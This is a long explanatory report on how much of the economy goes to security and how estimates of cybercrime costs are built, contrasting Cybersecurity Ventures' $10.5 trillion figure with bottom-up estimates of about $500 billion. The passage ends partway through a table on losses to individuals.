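# How much of the economy goes to security, and what AI may do to that share

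## What security overhead is and how it relates to GDP

Security overhead is the work, equipment and time an economy uses to prevent and detect theft, fraud and intrusion and to repair the damage. If these never happened, those resources could be used for something else. Stolen money is not part of the overhead, because theft transfers money without using it up.

Security overhead includes what companies spend on cybersecurity, such as firewalls, monitoring services, and staff who patch software and watch for break-ins. It also includes the fraud departments of banks, insurers and shops, and identity and payment checks, which range from a passport scan when a customer opens an account to a code on her phone when she pays. Another part is financial-crime compliance, in which banks are legally required to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transfers. Police forces, courts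 and prisons count only for the part of their work that concerns theft, fraud and intrusion.

Users' time is the part of security overhead that no one is billed for. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 review by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, requested by the UK Ministry of Defence, counts the inconvenience of security measures as a cost of defence, including important messages wrongly blocked by spam filters. Repairing the damage from crime also takes time. The review cites a survey by the US Identity Theft Resource Center in which victims of impersonation spent more than 300 hours putting things right in 2004 and 68 hours in 2009. The survey had only 203 respondents, all of whom had the centre's help, so the true average could be quite different.

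### Four types of cost

Most research in this area starts from the cost of crime, which is broader than security overhead. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a technical report from the AI governance institute GovAI, sorts these costs into four types, only some of which count as overhead.

| Cost type | What it covers | Examples | Part of the overhead? |
|---|---|---|---|
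| Direct loss | Money or property that passes from victim to criminal | Savings sent to a scammer, a ransom | No |
| Response cost | Spending after an incident to investigate, repair and compensate | Outside consultants, replacement devices, legal fees | Yes, except compensation and fines |
| Defence cost | Spending to prevent incidents, whether or not one occurs | Security staff, spam filters, training | Yes |
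| Indirect cost | Harm beyond the victim's own bill | Customers who give up online banking, stolen designs | No |

Compensation and fines are hard to classify. A bank that refunds a defrauded customer spends real money, but the refund only shifts the loss from the customer to the bank.

Studies also label costs differently. Anderson and colleagues count response costs, such as the hour a customer spends resetting an account, as direct losses. They class the cleaning of infected computers as an indirect loss, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues would call a payment for the same job a response cost. Two studies can therefore report very different "direct losses" from the same crimes.

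Studies also disagree about which crimes to include. Lukosiute and colleagues follow the US National Academies in separating cyber-dependent crimes, which target machines and data, from cyber-assisted crimes, which are older offences, such as fraud, that criminals now commit using technology. They include both, partly because criminals often turn stolen data into money through fraud. Anderson and colleagues use three categories: traditional crimes that have moved online (tax and welfare fraud), transitional crimes whose methods the internet changed (card fraud), and new crimes that exist only because of the internet. They estimate that the typical citizen's direct losses each year are a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars from traditional crimes, a few pounds, euros or dollars from transitional crimes, and well under one from new crimes. Indirect and defence costs may roughly equal what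 criminals earn from transitional crimes, but may be ten times what they earn from new crimes.

The measured total for cybercrime can change even when the amount of crime doesn't, because it depends on which crimes are counted. Welfare fraud cost Britain about £1.2 billion a year at the time of the 2012 review, and the government planned to move all welfare claims online in 2013. If cybercrime is defined as crime committed online, that move would have added the whole sum to the cybercrime total without a single extra false claim. Security overhead partly avoids this problem because it covers protection against theft and fraud however they are committed.

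### Transfers and resource costs

Suppose a thief uses $60 worth of work and tools to steal $100 from a bank customer. The customer spends $20 worth of time sorting out the account, and the bank spends $50 on monitoring. The total cost to the customer and the bank is $170, including the stolen $100. The resources used up come to $130, which includes the thief's $60 but not the stolen $100, because the thief still has that money. The security overhead is the $70 that appears in both totals, made up of the customer's $20 and the bank's $50.

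Economists call the $100 a transfer, meaning wealth that changes hands without being used up. The $130 is a resource cost. If the thief lives abroad, the $100 is still a transfer for the world as a whole, but the victim's country has lost it.

The overhead can be far larger than the thefts that prompt it. A thief who strips the lead from a church roof may earn a little money and leave a repair bill in the tens of thousands. Anderson and colleagues report that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention.

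High spending on protection relative to losses from theft does not prove waste, because the protection may be why theft is low. The usual economic test is whether another pound of defence saves at least a pound of losses. When a company applies this test it counts its own losses, but a government should count everyone's. Anderson and colleagues thought spending on spam filters failed the test, because arresting a small number of gangs would have been cheaper than internet providers paying for filters year after year. But the gangs were often in other countries, and police had little reason or opportunity to pursue them.

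### How GDP treats protective spending

The national accounts have no entry for security overhead. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across the economy, and an industry's value added is its output minus what it buys from other industries. Statistical offices follow common rules, most recently set out in the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). Under these rules, the same protection can raise GDP, leave it unchanged or be invisible in the accounts, depending on who pays for it and how.

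A shop that sells goods for $1,000 and pays suppliers $400 has value added of $600. If it hires an outside firm for $50 to watch for fraudulent payments, its value added falls to $550, the security firm adds $50 (assuming it buys in nothing itself), and the total is still $600. The United Nations' draft *Introduction* to the 2025 edition calls such a purchase intermediate consumption, meaning goods and services that a producer uses up in production. If the shop raises its prices to cover the fee, GDP in current money rises by $50, but statisticians then correct for the higher prices. If the security firm's staff would otherwise have produced something else, GDP is lower than it might have been, but the accounts don't record the difference.

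Guards on a shop's own payroll are even harder to find in the statistics. Another draft chapter, the United Nations' *Enterprises, establishments and industries*, lists security and surveillance among the "ancillary" activities that every business needs to run, along with bookkeeping and cleaning. When a business does this work itself on the same site, statisticians include the wages and equipment in its main activity, so a supermarket's guards are counted as part of retailing. To fix this, the chapter suggests a thematic or "satellite" account that gathers one activity from across all industries.

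Software follows a different rule if a business will use it in production for more than a year. Statisticians then count the purchase as investment, which is part of GDP. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives the example of a telecommunications company that pays $100 for a custom customer-service application. This is an investment, so GDP includes the $100. In another example, a software developer pays $25 for a three-month licence to a code-writing tool, which is an intermediate input. By the same logic, a bank that commissions its own fraud-detection system adds to measured GDP, while a rival that rents an equivalent system by the quarter does not. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, narrows the difference because security software becomes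 outdated quickly. The United Nations now encourages countries to publish net domestic product alongside GDP.

National accounts treat households and governments as final users, so a family's door lock and antivirus subscription count as household consumption, the police count as government consumption, and both add to GDP. Robert F. Kennedy objected to this in a March 1968 speech, quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-1141*, saying that the national product included special locks for people's doors and the jails for those who broke them. The time a family spends dealing with passwords and blocked cards adds nothing to GDP, because the accounts leave out most unpaid services that people perform for their own household.

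The crime itself mostly falls outside GDP. A transaction in the national accounts requires agreement on both sides, so theft does not count as one. *Illegal Activities in the 1993 SNA* (Havinga, Singh and colleagues, 2006), a UN Statistics Division paper, recommends recording extortion payments as a change in the volume of assets, separate from production. In principle, this would keep a ransom paid to hackers out of GDP. The paper recommends counting the money launderer's cut as payment for a service, and the margin of a dealer in stolen goods as value added, so both would in principle be part of GDP.

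### Regrettable spending

Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, quantified the kind of complaint Kennedy had made. They rebuilt the US accounts as a measure of economic welfare, leaving out spending on commuting, policing, sanitation, road maintenance and national defence because it gives nobody direct satisfaction but is "regrettably" necessary for other things.

They gave two reasons for removing defence. First, sensible countries want an army only because of the risk of war. Second, the accounts measure defence by its cost, which is a poor guide to what it achieves. US defence spending rose about a hundredfold between 1929 and 1965, but Americans did not become a hundred times safer. The cost of a given level of security had risen. The same argument applies to fraud. If criminals become more skilled and a bank doubles its fraud team to hold losses steady, its customers are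 no safer than before.

Nordhaus and Tobin estimated that overhead and regrettable spending rose from 8% to 16% of gross national product, a measure close to GDP, between 1929 and 1965. This estimate is not an early measurement of security overhead. In their tables, almost all of the increase came from defence, space research, foreign affairs and veterans' benefits. The category that includes civilian safety, along with sanitation and general government, was about 2.5% of national product in both years.

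They acknowledged that the line is hard to draw, and wrote that police protection could go in either group. They also conceded the objection that perhaps all our wants are regrettable necessities. Food relieves hunger and heating relieves cold, yet few people would exclude groceries from the national product. They argued only that a measure of welfare should account for the extra money people must spend to stay as well off when the world becomes more dangerous. They did not claim that this spending was a mistake, since people may be much better off with a police force than without one.

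### What a percentage depends on

Any statement that security takes some percentage of the economy rests on several decisions, and the answer can change severalfold with them.

Estimates of security overhead depend on what is counted. Counting only specialist cybersecurity firms will give a small number, and adding compliance staff, police, users' time and the minutes a cashier spends checking banknotes will give a much larger one. Insurance requires a finer judgement because much of a premium returns to policyholders as payouts. These are transfers, so only the insurer's running costs use up resources.

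Security can be measured by gross spending or by value added. In the telecommunications example, the software designer bought $20 of rent, electricity and other inputs to make its $100 product. Adding up every company's sales gives $120, although GDP is only $100. Security firms also buy from one another, so their total revenue counts some work twice. Dividing that total by GDP gives a ratio that is useful for following a trend but is not a share of GDP.

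Security overhead can be measured against totals other than GDP. Researchers can compare guards with all workers, or a bank's fraud budget with its revenue. The numerator and denominator should be counted on the same basis. For example, GDP omits nearly all other unpaid household work, so including unpaid time spent on passwords in the numerator makes security's share of GDP look too high.

When an estimate of security overhead includes losses, they can far outweigh everything else in it. In 2011 a report by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Detica attributed £21 billion of that to companies' losses from espionage and stolen business secrets. According to Anderson and colleagues, experts and the press widely disbelieved the £21 billion figure. Without it the total is £6 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP, and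 most of that is also losses. The widely quoted figure of $10.5 trillion a year for cybercrime worldwide includes losses too, so dividing it by world GDP does not give the security overhead.

AI has given people a practical reason to measure the current level of security overhead. Criminals can use AI to carry out existing frauds and attacks in greater volume, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses and stop fraud. Some AI developers have said they would add safeguards to their models if the damage reached a set threshold, but it is hard to tell how close a threshold is without knowing what cybercrime already costs. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a rise of about 20% in cybercrime costs would add $100 billion or more a year, enough to reach some companies' thresholds, and that cheaper versions of today's attacks could cause it. They leave open whether AI will raise or lower the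 total once defenders have adapted. They also doubt that anyone could observe such a rise directly, because the data on cybercrime are too incomplete.

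## The case that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year

The most widely quoted figures for the cost of cybercrime come from Cybersecurity Ventures, a US research company that publishes *Cybercrime Magazine*. It put the annual worldwide cost at $3 trillion in 2015, $6 trillion in 2021 and $10.5 trillion in 2025, and it forecasts $12.2 trillion for 2031. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025), an article introducing the company's annual report, makes the claim most fully. It calls cybercrime the greatest transfer of wealth in history and says that if cybercrime were a country, it would have the third-largest economy, after the United States and China.

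Braue puts US GDP in 2025 at around $30 trillion. World GDP is about 3.8 times that, or roughly $114 trillion. A cybercrime cost of $10.5 trillion is therefore about 9% of world GDP, and about $1,300 per person.

Steve Morgan, who founded Cybersecurity Ventures, says the figure includes stolen money, fraud and embezzlement, destroyed data, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and personal data, disruption after an attack, forensic investigation, system repairs, damage to reputation, legal costs and possibly fines. The list covers direct losses, response costs and indirect costs but not defence costs, so even an accurate figure would leave out a large part of security overhead.

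The comparison with national economies doesn't work either, because GDP measures what a country produces and the Cybersecurity Ventures figure measures harm. If an attack shuts a factory for a week, the figure includes the lost output, even though no criminal earns it. For the same reason, most of the items on Morgan's list are not transfers of wealth.

### Reasons to expect a large total

Victims report only a small share of cybercrime, according to estimates gathered by Lukosiute and colleagues. The head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center said its complaints represented 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates a reporting rate of about 14%, and businesses appear to report between 10% and 18%. If one victim in ten complains, and the others lose just as much on average, the true loss is ten times the reported one.

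The FBI centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, mostly from people in the United States, so even that tenfold correction gives only $166 billion. If cybercrime costs were proportional to GDP, the US share of $10.5 trillion would be about $2.8 trillion, 17 times as much. But complaints to the FBI mostly cover direct losses, so other kinds of cost could in principle make up the difference.

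Espionage may account for some of the losses that estimates of cybercrime miss. A company whose designs have been copied still has the designs, and may never learn of the theft. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that even a company that discovers the theft may not know for a long time what the thieves took, how they will use it or how much business it will lose. They leave stolen intellectual property out of their estimate of about $500 billion because it is so hard to value, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the total is too low.

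Attacks also harm people other than the victim. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, gives these spillovers as a reason companies, which weigh only their own losses, may spend too little on security. But its estimate for the United States, including indirect costs, was only $57 billion to $109 billion a year, or about 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP.

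*Overcome by cyber risks* (2015), an insurer-backed study from Risk Nexus, modelled different futures for the internet and produced a much larger number. Its best and worst forecasts up to 2030 differed by $120 trillion, or about 6% of world GDP over that period, mostly because of the accumulating costs of cyber incidents. This is probably the best support for the claim that insecurity could cost several per cent of world output. But because it compares two hypothetical futures, it is weak evidence of what cybercrime cost in any particular year.

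Estimates of indirect costs depend heavily on assumptions about how customers react. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a hypothetical US health insurer that lost 2.8 million patient records would suffer about $1.7 billion in damage over five years. Three-quarters of that came from lost contract revenue and customers the insurer failed to attract. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of existing estimates by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared this scenario with a real breach.

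The 2015 breach of the US health insurer Anthem affected about 80 million people. Anthem's revenue grew by 7% in both 2015 and 2016, up from 4% in 2014. Its profit margin fell from 3.5% in 2014 to 2.9% in 2016, then rose to 4.3% in 2017. Of 28 studies of breached companies covered by an earlier review, 20 found a statistically significant fall in the share price, but several later studies found a quick recovery or no reaction. Indirect costs are real, but there is little evidence that they are typically many times larger than the costs a company can see.

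### Where the $3 trillion came from

In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021), Gar Warner, an academic who studies cybercrime, follows Cybersecurity Ventures' footnotes and finds that its $3 trillion figure for 2015 comes from a single Microsoft blog post.

Microsoft published the post in January 2016 to advertise an online seminar about cyber defence. One sentence in it attributes to the World Economic Forum an estimate that cybercrime costs $3 trillion worldwide. The post doesn't give a year or a method for the estimate.

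The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, had made no such estimate. Its 2014 report with the consultancy McKinsey was about the benefits of technologies such as cloud computing and large-scale data analysis. The two organisations expected these technologies to create between $9.6 trillion and $21.6 trillion of value by 2020, and asked how much of that the world would miss out on if fear of cyberattacks slowed adoption.

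ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes two of the scenarios in its article *Cybercrime Hindering World Economy* (2014). In the milder one, threats grow gradually and the world loses $1.02 trillion of potential value over five to seven years. In the worse one, attacks become much more frequent and severe, governments restrict the flow of data across borders, and consumers turn against digital services. The loss is then $3.06 trillion, or about 14% of the technologies' potential value.

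So the original $3 trillion was a sum over several years, in a scenario that might never happen. It measured gains the world would fail to make and left out stolen money, fraud and repairs, the costs most people think of first. Warner spreads it over six years and gets an average of $500 billion a year. He attributes the whole loss to new regulation, but the scenario also includes wary consumers and cautious companies. He is right, though, that nobody had estimated a $3 trillion cost for 2015.

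### From $3 trillion to $10.5 trillion

Cybersecurity Ventures justified the rise to $6 trillion partly by the growth of the internet. According to Warner, its 2019 report said there were 2 billion internet users in 2015, predicted 6 billion by 2022, and argued that cybercrime grows with the number of people online, much as street crime once grew with population. By that reasoning the cost should have tripled to $9 trillion, so the company must also have used some other rule, which it has not published.

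The company describes what it does more plainly in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), where its editors write that they have been "compounding upward" from the figures for 2015 and 2021. Compounding means multiplying last year's figure by a growth rate to get this year's. The growth rates implied by the published figures are:

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Implied growth per year |
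|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | $3 trillion | $6 trillion | 12% |
| 2021–2025 | $6 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 15% |
| 2025–2031 | $10.5 trillion | $12.2 trillion | 2.5% |

Six trillion dollars growing at 15% a year for four years is $10.5 trillion. The 2025 figure is 3.5 times the 2015 figure regardless of how cybercrime changed in between, so any error in the 2015 figure is also multiplied by 3.5. Starting from Warner's $500 billion instead would give $1.75 trillion for 2025, although that wouldn't be a measurement either.

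The 2025 figure is also a forecast. Cybersecurity Ventures published it in November 2020 and was still using the same number, unadjusted for later events, in May 2025 and August 2026. Braue himself reports that the average ransom payment fell from $150,000 to $115,000 in a year, and that the share of companies refusing to pay rose from 50% to 64%.

The forecast for 2031 assumes that growth slows from 15% to 2.5% a year. At 15%, the cost would reach about $24 trillion by 2031, twice the company's forecast. Braue says growth will level off because cybercrime has become so large and there is only so much money to steal. That is plausible, but he gives no data from which to derive the 2.5% rate.

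### Checking the total against its parts

Cybersecurity Ventures has published some figures for particular crimes, and they add up to a small part of its total. It forecast that ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, would cost $20 billion in 2021. Warner points out that this is 0.33% of $6 trillion. Braue cites more than $1 trillion of losses from scams and $51 billion of proceeds from cryptocurrency crime in 2024. Even with no overlap, these would make up about a tenth of $10.5 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from harms such as lost productivity, stolen designs and damaged reputations, and the company doesn't say how much it assigns to each.

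CISA found that the $3 trillion and $6 trillion figures were 3 to 10 times higher than any other global estimate it reviewed, and that no detailed account of their assumptions was readily available. It attributes the $3 trillion to a 2015 report by Bank of America Merrill Lynch. CISA also found that both figures were about ten times larger than some of the costliest scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which are meant to describe extreme disasters. Lloyd's has since published a more expensive scenario, in which a major attack on a payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, according to the Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body. A cost of $10.5 trillion a year would equal three such attacks every year.

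Losses at individual companies point to a much lower total. CISA reports that the median loss from an incident is about 0.37% of the victim's annual revenue, and that even large incidents typically cost less than 1%. If every company in the world lost 1% of its revenue to an attack every year, the losses would equal about 2% of GDP, because companies also sell to one another and their total revenue is roughly twice GDP. Households' losses and knock-on effects would have to add more than three times as much to bring the total to 9%.

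### RAND's three models

RAND, a US policy research institute, has also produced figures in the trillions, and unlike Cybersecurity Ventures it published its method. Dreyer (2018), in *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*, provides a spreadsheet version, so anyone can change the assumptions and see what happens. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the value at risk in each industry and country.
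2. Estimate the direct cost, using the fraction of that value which attackers could reach and the damage an attack would do.
3. Use trade data from more than 60 countries to estimate the systemic cost, meaning the losses that spread to other industries when one is disrupted.

For example, suppose an industry owns $100 billion of intellectual property, attackers could reach 40% of it, and an attack would destroy or steal 5% of what they can reach. The direct cost is 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion. RAND's models also apply this calculation to physical assets and income, then add the losses of customers and suppliers.

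RAND ran the calculation with three sets of inputs, which Lukosiute and colleagues describe. Model 1 takes both the share of value exposed and the damage an attack does from a Deloitte study of about 50 Dutch companies. Deloitte's *Cyber Value at Risk in the Netherlands*, based on the same research, put the value the country loses through cyber risk at €10 billion. Model 2 uses the Dutch figures for damage but estimates the exposed value from the accounts of 4,447 listed companies. Model 3 uses about 900 recorded incidents.

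| Model | Main source of inputs | Direct cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | 4,447 listed companies, with Dutch figures for damage | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | About 900 recorded incidents | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

In all three models, adding the knock-on effects roughly triples the direct cost, so most of the difference between their totals comes from the direct costs.

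Models 1 and 2 leave out the probability of an attack. In the example above, the attack would cost $2 billion, but if it has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the expected cost is $40 million a year. RAND's figures correspond to the $2 billion, so they describe what the world could lose if the attacks happened, which may be far more than it actually loses.

Model 2 also treats everything as exposed. It estimates each industry's value from companies' research spending, assets and profits, without removing the parts that no hacker could reach. The researchers acknowledged that even a cornfield would count. This is the main reason the result is more than ten times that of model 1. Model 2's total of $10.1 trillion happens to be close to Cybersecurity Ventures' $10.5 trillion, but it isn't an estimate of annual losses, so it doesn't independently support that figure.

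Model 3 does use real losses. The researchers divided the loss from each incident by the victim's revenue, then repeatedly drew from these ratios at random and applied the results to the output of whole industries. In effect, they assumed every company in an industry had suffered an incident like those in the database. But the database mostly contains incidents that attracted publicity or that companies had to disclose, and these are unusually expensive.

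The database has a few enormous losses and many small ones. CISA cites an analysis of 921 incidents from the database that found an average loss of $7.8 million but a median of $250,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how often the largest losses are drawn. When RAND applied the method to the United States alone, the median result was $242 billion, but one result in twenty was above $7.7 trillion.

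The report's summary, quoted in Schneier's *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* (2018), gives a range of 1.1% to 32.4% of GDP and warns that the results are very sensitive to the inputs. Schneier, a security expert who advised the project, thought it was the best attempt he had seen but described the results as "all over the map". Lukosiute and colleagues think the models could be useful for worst-case planning but have very low confidence in them as estimates of the actual cost of cybercrime.

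### Detica's £27 billion and the incentive to publish large numbers

Britain had a similar argument in 2011 over a Detica report, commissioned by the Cabinet Office, which estimated that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Citizens and the government each accounted for only £3 billion. The other £21 billion, which was widely disbelieved, was for espionage and stolen business secrets, the hardest losses to observe.

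According to Anderson and colleagues, many people saw the Detica report as an attempt to talk up the threat, and this scepticism led the Ministry of Defence to request their 2012 review. They objected that one of Detica's four categories, the costs "as a consequence of" cybercrime, combined direct losses, which researchers could in principle measure, with the effects of stolen intellectual property, which they mostly couldn't. But Detica had published a breakdown, so critics could remove the part they doubted, which nobody can do with the $10.5 trillion figure. Detica's figure was also only about a fifth as large as the $10.5 trillion, relative to the size of the economy.

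Security companies benefit when customers think the threat is large. CISA notes that they often use national totals to urge investment, usually without evidence that their products would reduce the losses. Eric Cole, who runs a security consultancy, sponsored Cybersecurity Ventures' 2025 report. Braue quotes him saying that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up". Anderson and colleagues write that police and security agencies can also have reasons to exaggerate.

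The $10.5 trillion figure isn't based on any measurement, which is a better reason to reject it than its source's incentive to exaggerate. An incentive doesn't show that a number is wrong, and other security companies have published much lower ones. *Net Losses*, a 2014 report by the antivirus company McAfee and the Washington think tank CSIS, put the global cost of cybercrime at $375 billion to $575 billion, including stolen intellectual property and missed opportunities. A year earlier, McAfee and CSIS had given an upper limit of $1 trillion.

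### Who still uses the figure

Cybersecurity Ventures repeated its figures in August 2026 in an article promoting a collection of statistics by SWIF, an IT management and security company. Lukosiute and colleagues also list an estimate of $9.5 trillion for 2024 from the security company eSentire, which they classify as having no published method.

Microsoft's *Building a safer world with our partners*, an announcement of a new security service, cites a rise in the cost of cybercrime from $3 trillion to $6 trillion and then $10.5 trillion, a series that began with Microsoft's own blog post. In a press release in Indonesia, Microsoft (2023) described cybercrime as the third-largest cause of economic loss in the world. Cybersecurity Ventures made a different claim, comparing the cost of cybercrime with the third-largest economy, and the $10.5 trillion figure doesn't support Microsoft's version.

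The figure is not a sound basis for estimating the cost of cybercrime or judging whether that cost is rising. It also can't be used to calculate security overhead, because it doesn't separate response costs from losses. Its list of costs is a useful reminder of what to consider in a complete estimate, and RAND's models can help governments and insurers think about how bad a very large attack might be.

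Using the wrong figure matters for AI policy. A 20% rise in cybercrime would reach some AI developers' damage thresholds if cybercrime now costs about $500 billion a year, but a 1% rise would be enough if it already costs $10.5 trillion.

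## The case that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions

Researchers who distrust the trillion-dollar figures usually divide cybercrime into types, estimate the cost of each from surveys, bank records or crime reports, and add up the results. Most of their totals fall between $70 billion and $1 trillion a year. The most thorough recent estimate, from Lukosiute and colleagues, is about $500 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world GDP. These researchers publish their calculations, so anyone can rework them, but some of the steps are weak.

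### Adding up crimes one at a time

In a 2012 review, Anderson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to estimate the cost of cybercrime. For each crime they used the best figure they could find, sometimes for Britain and sometimes for the world. To convert between the two, they assumed that Britain had 5% of world GDP and, unless they had reason to think otherwise, 5% of the crime. They ignored anything that cost less than $10 million a year worldwide.

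They also declined to print totals because they expected people to quote the totals without the caveats. The subtotals below are sums of their entries, mostly for 2010 and 2011, and only the orders of magnitude are reliable.

| Group | Main items | Worldwide cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Takings from new crimes | Phishing, fake antivirus software, advance-fee fraud | $2.5 billion |
| Losses from transitional crimes | Card fraud, hijacked office phone systems | $14 billion |
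| Banks' and shops' own defences | Card terminals, online banking security | $3.4 billion |
| Business lost through fear of fraud | Wary shoppers, good orders that merchants refused | $30 billion |
| General protection and clean-up | Antivirus, patching, cleaning infected computers, police | $25 billion |
| Tax and welfare fraud | Mostly false statements about income or circumstances | $150 billion |

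The entries add up to $225 billion, but excluding tax and welfare fraud leaves about $75 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world GDP at the time.

The largest items apart from tax fraud are among the least certain. The biggest of these, $20 billion, is for valid orders that online merchants rejected. A survey by the card-processing company Cybersource found that British merchants rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Cybersource sells fraud prevention, so Anderson and colleagues cut the rate to 2%. They applied it to about £50 billion of online shopping, which gave £1 billion for Britain, and scaled that up to the world. A different guess at the rejection rate would change the total by more than criminals earned from phishing.

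The comparison between the cost of protection and what criminals took is more reliable because the gap is so wide. General protection and clean-up cost about ten times what criminals took through the new crimes. The spam network described earlier is the extreme case. If the network, which sent a third of the world's spam, also accounted for a third of the spending on spam prevention, the world spent at least $120 on stopping its spam for every dollar its owners made.

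Older property crime has the opposite pattern. Anderson and colleagues cite Canadian figures for 2003, when crime cost victims $47 billion, the justice system $13 billion and private defences $10 billion. Protection and punishment together cost about half as much as the crimes. One reason for the difference is that every computer owner needs protection from online gangs, however few gangs there are. Anderson and colleagues estimate that police worldwide spend only about $400 million a year on cybercrime, half of it by the United States. They recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on arrests.

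Criminals' income is a poor guide to what the newer crimes cost, because the amount stolen is only about a tenth of the total.

### The 2019 repeat

Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found a similar pattern of costs per citizen. Payment fraud and similar offences cost the typical citizen tens of dollars or euros a year. Defending against the infrastructure that criminals use for these offences and for the new computer crimes cost tens of dollars more.

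The 2012 paper was less clear about payment fraud. Its abstract puts the cost at a few dollars per person, and its conclusion at a few tens of dollars. These figures are compatible if they count different things. Card fraud alone cost about $7 per person in Britain, or about $45 including business lost through fear of fraud. Estimates of defence costs also vary. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton 2019), a talk by one of the researchers, gives about $100 per person, well above the "tens of dollars" in the published abstract.

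Individual crimes changed a great deal over the seven years. Payment fraud more than doubled in value, but payments grew even faster, so fraud took a slightly smaller share of them. Telecoms fraud fell from $40 billion to $29 billion a year as calls became cheaper. Cryptocurrency crime, which barely existed in 2012, reached about $2 billion a year by Clayton's estimate. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a summary on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that sales of unlicensed drugs and of pirated software and music fell.

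The researchers also confirmed a guess from 2012 that about half of property crime, by number of offences and by value, now happens online. They relied on victim surveys from several countries, but Clayton warned that the surveys asked different questions and that scaling them up to whole populations needs care. A project covering six European countries found losses of about €10 per person a year, while an Australian survey suggested hundreds of dollars.

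### How the $500 billion estimate works

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime costs. They took seven directly from the original sources and roughly calculated the other 20 from sources that had measured something narrower, such as losses in one country. The evidence included complaints to the authorities, surveys of victims, payments into criminals' known cryptocurrency wallets, scammers' earnings and economic models. Several figures from market research and security companies had no published method.

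They judge these estimates against a simple formula:

**Total cost = the sum, over all types of crime, of (population at risk × share victimised in a year × average cost per victim)**

For example, a US survey found that 1.08% of adults lost money to bank or card fraud in a year, with an average loss of $3,546 per victim. With 267 million adults, that is about 2.9 million victims and $10 billion in losses. Repeating the calculation for every other crime and adding the results would give the national total.

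Each method leaves out or distorts part of the formula. Cryptocurrency records show payments to criminals but miss losses in ordinary money. Databases of publicised attacks overstate the average cost, and complaint centres undercount the victims. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of random samples because these reach victims who never told the authorities. They use one survey for businesses and another for individuals, then add an estimate of spending on defence.

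### Losses to businesses

The business estimate starts from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs with the Home Office. The 2025 edition covered 2,180 businesses. Each was asked what its most disruptive incident of the past year cost, so Lukosiute and colleagues need several more steps to reach a worldwide annual total.

| Step | Value | Running result |
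|---|---|---|
| Businesses with a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | |
| Share of those that suffered a harmful outcome | 16% | 6.9% of businesses |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | £568 per business |
| Conversion to dollars | 1.28 | $727 per business |
| Allowance for other incidents that year | × 3 | $2,180 per business |
| UK businesses with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1 billion |
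| Allowance for the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.6 billion |
| UK to world GDP | × 32 | $180 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result up to $200 billion. They attribute about $125 billion of it to response costs and the rest to direct losses.

Three of the multipliers are judgements. If each were 30% too high, the result would be more than double what it should be. The multiplier for incidents other than a business's worst one is the least certain. The survey's answers imply that the average affected business faced about 20 attacks in the year, but most attacks do no harm. The worldwide total would be $60 billion if only the worst incident were costly, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. Lukosiute and colleagues set this multiplier at three because a few large incidents probably account for most of the damage.

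The public-sector multiplier looks too high. The calculation divides by 56%, the share of British GDP left for businesses after subtracting government spending of about 44%. But much of that spending goes on pensions and benefits, which are transfers, and public bodies produce a much smaller share of output. If they produce a fifth of it, the multiplier should be 1.25, which would bring the worldwide figure down to about $125 billion.

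The survey could also miss the most expensive attacks. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost figures had 250 or more employees, and some British companies employ over 100,000 people. Including even one company of that size in the sample could change the average substantially.

### Losses to individuals

To estimate individuals' losses, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles. It covered six crimes: bank and card fraud, goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, advance-fee fraud, extortion and overpayment scams. Multiplying the share of adults affected by the average loss for each crime, then adding the results, gives about $49 per adult per year.

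Multiplying by 1.25 for inflation, by 267 million US adults and by 3.8 for the ratio of world to US GDP then gives about $62 billion for the six crimes worldwide. Finally, the estimate divides this by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals, but the published table is inconsistent at this step.

| Share of cybercrime that the six crimes cover | Worldwide losses to individuals | Total including businesses and defence |
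|---|---|---|
| 30%, used in the table's formula | About $210 billion | About $510 billion |
| 26%, implied by the table's stated result | $240 billion | $540 billion |
| 14%, listed in the table as the input | About $440 billion | About $740 billion |

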